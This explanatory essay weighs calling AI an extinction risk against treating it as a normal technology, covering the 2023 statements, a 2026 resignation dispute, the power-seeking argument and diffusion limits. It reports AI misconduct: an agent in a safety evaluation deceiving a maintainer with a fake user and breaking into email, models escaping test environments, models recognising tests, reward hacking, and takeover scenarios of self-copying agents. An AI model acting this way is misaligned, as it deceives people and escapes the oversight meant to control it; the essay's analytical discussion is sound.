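# Should AI be described as an extinction risk or as an incremental advance in computing?

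## What the dispute is about

Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about how to describe artificial intelligence (AI) to the public. Some think that advanced AI could kill every human being and that the public should be told so plainly. Others see AI as one more advance in computing, or as a powerful but ordinary technology like electricity, and think that talk of extinction distorts policy. The disagreement is years old, but it became a public quarrel in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Within a week, President Donald Trump was calling the danger a hoax, in posts that Basu described in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). In *Why did this AI doomer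 moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that people more senior than Coxon had made much the same claim at least four times since 2023. He thinks this warning spread because Americans had turned against data centers a few months earlier and were ready to listen, and he adds that a claim can snowball this way whether it is true or false.

### Terms

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, for instance if a system that nobody can stop spreads a pathogen that kills everyone. *Existential risk* is broader and also includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, give the example of a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, which most people might live through. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm from which humanity could recover, such as an AI-assisted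 pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected.

News coverage often blurs the difference between extinction and other catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has given odds of 10% to 20%, which Axios presents as the chance of human extinction and Lichtenberg as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean extinction. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. These estimates are not directly comparable because they refer to different events.

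*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The usual account is that it might arise through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research faster. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). Most of the fear is about this future system, not the chatbots people use now. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about what recursive self-improvement would produce.

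*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Brookings describes a small, real case. Developers trained a program to play a racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go to whoever raced well. The program learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It worked properly, but the developers had rewarded the wrong thing. In a well-known thought experiment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the same error in a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else. People would try to stop it, and it works to prevent them because a stopped machine makes no paper clips.

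That last step is *loss of control*, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects this to happen if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, in which case, he wrote, "most people could die". Permanent loss of control would already be an existential catastrophe under the definition above, but extinction is a further step that needs its own argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would manage to annihilate the species.

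### Likelihood, wording and policy

People who argue about AI and extinction often conflate three questions: how likely extinction is, how to describe it in public, and what policy should assume. An answer to one need not settle the others.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that recent advances had perhaps raised the probability of some future AI wiping out humanity. They argued that extreme risks belong in the public conversation but should not dominate it. Policy should begin with more urgent harms, they wrote, and build institutions that could also handle new dangers as people learn about them. Brookings published a similar view in July 2025, which held that building superintelligence without progress on alignment would be extremely risky, but that the prospect was remote and other work came first. Its judgment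 that the prospect was remote has held up poorly, because it depended on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. By September 2026 Amodei was citing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). The form of the argument is still sound, since a person can rank a danger low because it is far off without thinking it imaginary.

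Others do the opposite, combining a high estimate of the risk with mild language. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon alleges that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Even Coxon called the word "doom" "kind of silly" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

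People can also think extinction is improbable and still want governments to prepare for it. Grey and Segerie describe researchers who argue that prevention deserves effort even at low odds because extinction is irreversible, leaving nobody a chance to learn from it and do better next time. Some critics say little about the odds. According to Fortune (2026), the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz objected that Coxon had named no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct, and that such generalities frighten people and lead to "terrible policy".

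The questions bear on each other, but only with the help of further premises. For example, Lazar and colleagues responded to a group of scientists and executives who had just signed a warning about extinction by asking whether the signers thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centers at once. This inference from probability to policy depends on a premise about timing, which Lazar and colleagues suspected most of the signers would reject. Inferences from motive also need further premises. If a company profits from sounding dangerous, that is a reason to examine its choice of words, but it is a poor guide to whether the danger exists.

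### What "incremental" can mean

The phrase "incremental advance" is also ambiguous. People who use it may mean that AI's capabilities improve in small steps, with each model somewhat better than the one before. They may mean that its social effects arrive slowly, because even a very good invention takes time to spread through firms, institutions and daily life, a process called *diffusion*. Or they may mean that AI is a tool people use, like a spreadsheet, and not an agent that pursues its own goals.

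These claims are independent. A laboratory could make a sudden leap in capability, and hospitals could still need ten years to buy, test and trust the result. Conversely, a modest improvement can reach hundreds of millions of people in one software update. Neither the pace of capability nor the pace of its effects settles whether AI is a tool, since an agent can also improve in small steps.

The claim about tools is the hardest of the three to pin down. Brookings argued in 2025 that AI models do nothing unless humans tell them to, and that any appearance of purposes of their own is an illusion. That view may be right about what goes on inside the machine and can still predict behavior poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, the Associated Press reported. Whether or not a group of AI models has purposes, its owners have to contain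 it, which they don't have to do with a spreadsheet.

None of the three claims implies that AI is harmless, either. The standard illustration of how small steps add up is a lake. If someone pours an ounce of water into the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months, there is almost nothing to see after 60 years. After 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full, though no doubling was different in kind from the last. Brookings describes this example but rejects it as a model of AI because exponential growth in a finite system must end. That is true, but the limit may be well above the level at which AI starts to cause serious problems. A small step can also cross a threshold. Grey and Segerie worry about the point at which one motivated person with AI assistance can do what used to take a team of experts with substantial resources.

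Grey and Segerie use the term "systemic risks" for harms that develop slowly as AI becomes part of economies and governments, such as power gathering in fewer hands or people coming to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. These harms can occur without any single system misbehaving. Because each change is small, people may never object. Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity among the existential outcomes.

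Tools do what their users want, and some users want to hurt people. In what Grey and Segerie call misuse, the AI may work exactly as its designers planned while a person directs it to write malware or help with a bioweapon. Some of AI's severest critics are among those who insist most firmly that it is a product with makers, not a mind of any kind. In March 2023, four of them wrote a joint reply to an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems.

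### The letter and the statement of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Early signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), and the letter now has 31,810 signatures. It does not use the word "extinction", but the dangers it describes range from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete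 and replace us".

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The institute had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models in its first footnote. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", which in their view exaggerate what the systems can do and shift responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted regulation that forces companies to document their training data and answer for their systems' outputs. They also charged that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. This is a little overstated, since the institute raised propaganda and asked for liability when AI causes harm, but it did not mention exploited workers or the taking of data to build commercial products.

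The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It states in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared the concern. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of release, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

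Unlike the letter, which had demanded action without mentioning extinction, the statement named extinction but did not say what governments should do. Signers did not have to agree on a probability, a date or a remedy, which must have made it easier to gather so many of them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was a little more specific in the press release, where he said that governments should grapple with immediate problems such as misinformation and malicious use and also confront the threat to human existence.

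Critics responded at once, and Lazar and colleagues published their reply the same day. They objected to the word "priority" because a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and they did not think this risk was. They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng subtitled his response, *Existential Risk?*, "I Don't Get It!" and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he believed most of the signers were sincere, but he judged the risk low. He also thought that a public fixation on it would suit the industry, because it costs companies less to discuss a hypothetical threat than to repair present harms.

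The demands have grown since then. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban superintelligence development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. 134,015 people have signed it. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg.

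### Four positions

Those who warn of extinction think the chance is large enough, and the plans for controlling superintelligence weak enough, that the public should be told plainly. In a 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead treat AI as a *normal technology*, one that may transform society, but gradually and under human control, and they would base policy on that expectation. A third group, which includes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, considers the warnings exaggerated or self-serving. Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026) that Huang sees a "0% chance" of doomsday. A fourth group argues that attention to extinction reduces attention to the harms AI already causes. Gebru and Bender were already making this *distraction argument* in March 2023.

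The camps overlap more than their members sometimes admit. Narayanan co-wrote both the 2023 reply about urgency and the later essay. Marcus thinks the idea of extinction by 2030 is absurd, but he expects superintelligence eventually. He also believes that AI is doing real damage now, and he blames a decade of doom talk for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

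## The case for warning of extinction

People who want to warn the public that AI could cause human extinction need to show that the danger is real and that blunt warnings do more good than mild ones. Nick Bostrom published an influential argument for the danger in 2012, and most later versions rest on five premises.

1. AI will exceed humans at most tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give AI systems the goals that their developers intend.
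3. Systems with many different goals have reason to gain resources and to resist anyone who would stop them. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*.
4. Competition pushes developers to build and deploy such systems anyway.
5. If people lose control of such systems, everyone could die.

Of the argument's five premises, only instrumental convergence is conceptual. It is supposed to follow from what it means to have a goal, so a person could accept it before anyone had built an AI system. The other four are empirical claims about technology, training methods, how companies and governments behave, and what it would take to kill eight billion people.

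The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a well-known version of this argument with similar steps, which Thorstad (2026) reproduces to criticize it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith's version ends with humanity losing all its power, so a warning about extinction also needs the last premise on the list.

### Capability, training and competition

Christiano expects AI to overtake people soon. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, points out that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. He was persuaded partly by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He also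 cited a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, on how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. He had changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it toward outputs that score well, rather than by writing goals into it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they rate highly. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Hinton and Christiano called the method a temporary band-aid when they spoke in Toronto in November. They object that a model can learn to produce answers people like without acquiring the goals people had in mind.

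This can go wrong in two standard ways. Sometimes the reward itself is faulty, as in the racing game. In other cases the reward is fine, but the agent learns to pursue something that merely accompanied it in training. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests in levels where keys were plentiful. Researchers call this second failure *goal misgeneralization*, and it may go unnoticed until conditions change.

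Hinton says that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things. He seems to be right that one does not guarantee the other, since plenty of clever people have been cruel. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues instead that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did not, people would have other powerful AI systems on their side. The second argument is better, but it assumes that developers can align at least some powerful systems, which the premise about training puts in doubt.

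Christiano told his Toronto audience about a recent safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, because this would help it complete a challenge. To get past a human maintainer, the agent hid the evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. The episode shows a system using deception and theft to complete a task when nobody had asked for either. It isn't evidence of a secret long-term goal, because the agent was working on the task it had been set.

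According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. People who work on alignment at the companies do not claim to have solved it. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

The premise about competition explains why developers who believe all this would carry on. In Coxon's account, reported in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, researchers at the labs see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Countries may reason the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a US government commission that in 2024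 recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. They argue that such a race would weaken safety practices, and that the winner might then lose control of what it had built. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, some of the pressure on American companies comes from a race that China has not joined.

Christiano adds that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. A company that slowed down for safety could therefore lose its methods to a rival that did not. He wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view.

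Competition is also the only premise that a warning can make false. If companies and governments are frightened into agreeing to slow down, the pressure to deploy goes away, and the people who raised the alarm may later look foolish. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon thought the July attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs about the pace of development more feasible, but he did not believe the United States was on track to prevent a global race.

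### From near-certainty to one in ten

People who accept the argument differ widely in how confident they are in its conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". He has also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

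Some of this gap comes from different assumptions rather than disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares address what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next ten years, including the possibility that nobody builds it. The estimates also spread out because the argument depends on five premises, so people with fairly similar opinions about each one can reach very different totals. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, ends up at 33%, while someone who gives each a 60% chance ends up at 8%.

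Christiano's Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, are the most careful recent warning by anyone of his standing. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening at length. Christiano began with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and control the Earth as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he put the odds at "something like a coin flip". He told Patel that the risk for the coming year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

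In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarizes the scenario Christiano has in mind. In it, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of that company and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government.

Christiano was more guarded about deaths. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition, or soon afterwards if people could no longer keep their environment habitable, and he said that takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die. Wells summarizes this in his subtitle as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than any sentence he quotes. Christiano's central forecast is about takeover, so his view is important evidence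 for existential risk but less direct evidence for extinction.

Others who make this argument are more hopeful, or at least came to it reluctantly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, describes what he considers the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem and then outlines how people might solve it. Bengio, in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, recalls that he had been a "huge proponent" of AI's benefits and had believed that scientific advances should always be positive. He says love for his children forced him to reconsider. His change of mind is little evidence that he is right, but it makes his view harder to dismiss as lifelong pessimism.

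### Does intelligence lead to power-seeking?

Bostrom's paper-clip machine takes resources and resists anyone who tries to stop it because both help it make paper clips. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably behave in these ways, whatever their final goals.

Thorstad thinks this conflates claims of very different strength. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but not that the agent will therefore pursue it, because agents have more than one goal. Money would be useful to him in many ways, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. And an agent that does pursue power may want only a little. The takeover argument depends on the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower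 humanity. Thorstad calls this claim *catastrophic goal pursuit* and argues that its leading defenses fail.

The informal defense is that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that misaligned systems will seek power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires systems so badly misaligned that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals. The agent with the keys was very simple, while language models have a good grasp of morality and of what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused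 and gave sensible moral reasons.

The formal defense is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is how well the agent can expect to do from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for the current state, and V\* is the total reward from the best plan that starts there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets just for being in that state, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

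Turner and colleagues then compare states by swapping rewards among them. If one state opens up every future that another does, allowing for a change of labels, then at least as many swaps give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A second theorem shows, similarly, that moves which keep more options open tend to be best. A machine that is switched off has only one future, staying off, so under most ways of assigning rewards the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

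Thorstad criticizes how people use the theorems, not the mathematics itself. In the theorems, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales can have plenty of power without harming anyone. The result also depends on how the model is drawn. If a modeler replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave, the same theorem implies that most agents will prefer to enter it. So either engineers have an easy fix for dangerous AI, or counting options is a poor way to predict behavior.

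His most damaging objection is that counting swaps does not show how likely each outcome is. A man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped. But it isn't luck that he helps her, because his values came from his upbringing and character rather than from chance. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of swaps that favor crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Training does not assign values at random either, so we can learn little from the theorems about the systems that companies build.

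The best reply drops the theorems and relies on evidence about training. The warning requires much less than Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit, which covers a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. A system can also know what is right without doing it. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in a conversation, where it was asked only for an answer. The Claude agent in the UK evaluation could presumably have explained what is wrong with fake users and stolen email, but it resorted to both when a person blocked its task. It took the access because access was useful, as instrumental convergence predicts.

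Still, one mailbox is far from the disempowerment of humanity, and Thorstad can fairly ask for an argument that connects the two. People who warn of extinction can reply that an agent takes only what it can reach, and that more capable AI can reach more. But an agent's other values might also limit what it takes, as Thorstad's do in the bank example, and nobody knows how well the values instilled by training would hold up in a system much more capable than its makers. Instrumental convergence, in the form the argument needs, is therefore an empirical claim like the rest, supported by some small-scale evidence.

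### From takeover to the death of everyone

Killing everyone would be far harder than killing most people. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, describes a study he led of how AI might do it. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilization as extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

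The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the result would be catastrophic, but some people would most likely survive. People would also survive faster global warming of the ordinary kind, if necessary by moving to the poles. The researchers judged engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They came to a similar conclusion about the deliberate, large-scale release of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

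Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as its objective and control over the physical systems that create the threat. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed, because someone or something would still have to deal with the survivors. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that a developer might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. He considers it "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone.

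This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction follows automatically from a misaligned machine, but a weaker one to someone who expects a takeover first, because a takeover would make extinction more plausible, though not certain. Systems that had already taken over in Christiano's sense would control a great deal of physical infrastructure, would no longer need to hide, and might well be able to run without human help. They might not need extinction as an objective either. People could die because the systems put the land, air and energy to other uses, much as people have driven animals extinct without wishing them harm. But the systems would have to be completely indifferent to humans. Keeping a few thousand people alive takes very few resources, so a system that cared about humans even slightly could spare enough of them to continue the species.

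A more practical objection concerns bioweapons. After the September warnings, several researchers told Business Insider that designing a dangerous virus on a computer is a long way from having one, according to 凤凰网's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a summary in Chinese. Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesizers, said somebody would still have to make the virus in a laboratory and test whether it spread and stayed dangerous. Those properties depend on complicated biology that nobody can simply design at a desk. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads a university in Abu Dhabi, said that people who equate a blueprint with a virus are either lying for attention or ignorant. The computational biologist Claus Wilke doubts that a designed virus could be both highly lethal and highly contagious, according to Belshaw (2026) in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going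 to kill us all any time soon*.

These are strong objections to the idea that a chatbot could end the world from a data center. They are weaker against an AI that can pay people to do the laboratory work or deceive them into doing it, although it would still have to wait for the results of slow experiments. No large-scale AI-enabled biological attack has ever happened, which is one reason experts still disagree about how worried to be, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains.

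Most warnings about AI and biology concern something smaller than extinction. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, signed an open letter asking for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which reported the letter, also cited researchers who ranked AI risks and defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is about one in every 8,000 people.

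### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and predicted systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

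As Stanciuc sets out his position, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He did not claim that the work was fake. In an interview the next day, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing ahead. He worried, too, that models now recognize when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, its developers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere.

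Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees' shares vest only after six. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI.

Hubinger replied within a day. "Jacob is correct," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" within a few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. Researchers at OpenAI also backed the warning, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back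 an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Hubinger's reply matters more than the resignation because it was still his job to solve the problem when he admitted that his company had no plan for it. His reply shows that at least some of the people responsible for safety believe what Coxon said they believe. Whether they are right depends on their premises, and neither post contains an argument for those.

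The two men also gave different dates. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, about four years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina reported that one researcher put the chance of humanity being wiped out by 2030 at over 10%. This seems to combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline.

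### Why say it in public?

A person could accept every premise and still prefer to raise the matter quietly with governments. The main argument against doing so is about consent. If Hubinger is right, a few companies are exposing everyone alive to a risk of death that a surgeon would have to disclose to a patient, and most of those people have never agreed to it or even heard of it. Hinton's argument is more political. He told the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* that voters who understand the dangers can put "counter pressure" on politicians.

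Consent requires information that people can use, and the warnings have been weaker at providing it. Axios thought its readers needed to know what the insiders believed, but called their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Jetelina, who works in public health and is well placed to judge a claim about pandemics, wrote that she did not know whether the extinction talk was accurate, a ploy to raise valuations or a distraction, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. Christiano's lectures were more usable because he defined the event, gave a time period and said what the odds depended on.

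Another reason to warn early is that nobody can wait for proof of extinction, and proof of a takeover may come too late to act on. Precautions also take time. If fixing the labs' security alone takes six to twelve months, and Christiano is right that there is a serious risk within the same period, then waiting for clearer evidence means going without that precaution. The same argument could be made about any imaginable disaster, so it needs some threshold of evidence. Those who warn about AI would answer that they have met it, because models have already escaped from tests and deceived people.

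Another argument for warning of extinction is that milder words mislead. Coxon complained that executives soften their language for the press. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian legislators that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. When frightened experts talk only about "challenges" and "responsible development", the public will reasonably conclude that they are not frightened, which distorts the debate as much as exaggeration does.

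But a rule against misleading people applies to strong words too. Someone who is estimating the risk of an AI takeover, or of a pandemic that kills a million people, misleads the public by calling it extinction. Marks's parenthesis, "or similarly bad outcomes", is clumsy and appeared in few headlines, but it is probably closer to what most of these researchers believe.

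## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to both the wording of the warnings and the reasoning behind them. They think that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand how a technology comes to change the world, and so look for the danger in the wrong place. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of about 15,000 words that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

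"AI as Normal Technology" makes three claims by calling AI normal. The first is that today's AI is a tool, not a humanlike intelligence. The second is a prediction that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, while people and organizations stay in control. The third is that people should treat AI as a tool they can keep control of, which the paper argues requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

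A person could agree that current chatbots are tools and still expect their successors to be something else. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) forecast that people will stay in control of AI, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", because human choices could still lead to radically different futures. They include among these the future in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents soon outdo humans at virtually everything. Their forecast therefore depends partly on people choosing to stay in control.

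### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how earlier inventions spread, whereas many arguments about AI's effects start from what the newest model can do. They separate *invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, from *innovation*, the products that firms build with those methods. Then comes *adoption*, when a person or firm decides to use a product, and finally *diffusion*, as society changes around it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides Narayanan made for the World Bank, divides this path into four stages, each with its own speed limits.

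| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product | Capability runs ahead of reliability, and errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn and to change their habits |
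| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Limits on progress in methods matter least to the argument. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor think their conclusion would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit, because the later stages would still take time.

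Products take longer to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they have to practice on roads with people on them, and the same process took more than two decades.

A system can also be capable without being reliable. Narayanan explained the difference in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* Suppose an AI agent is 70% accurate. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can use it for those, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, the company can't safely leave it unsupervised with anything important. Narayanan and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but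 reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

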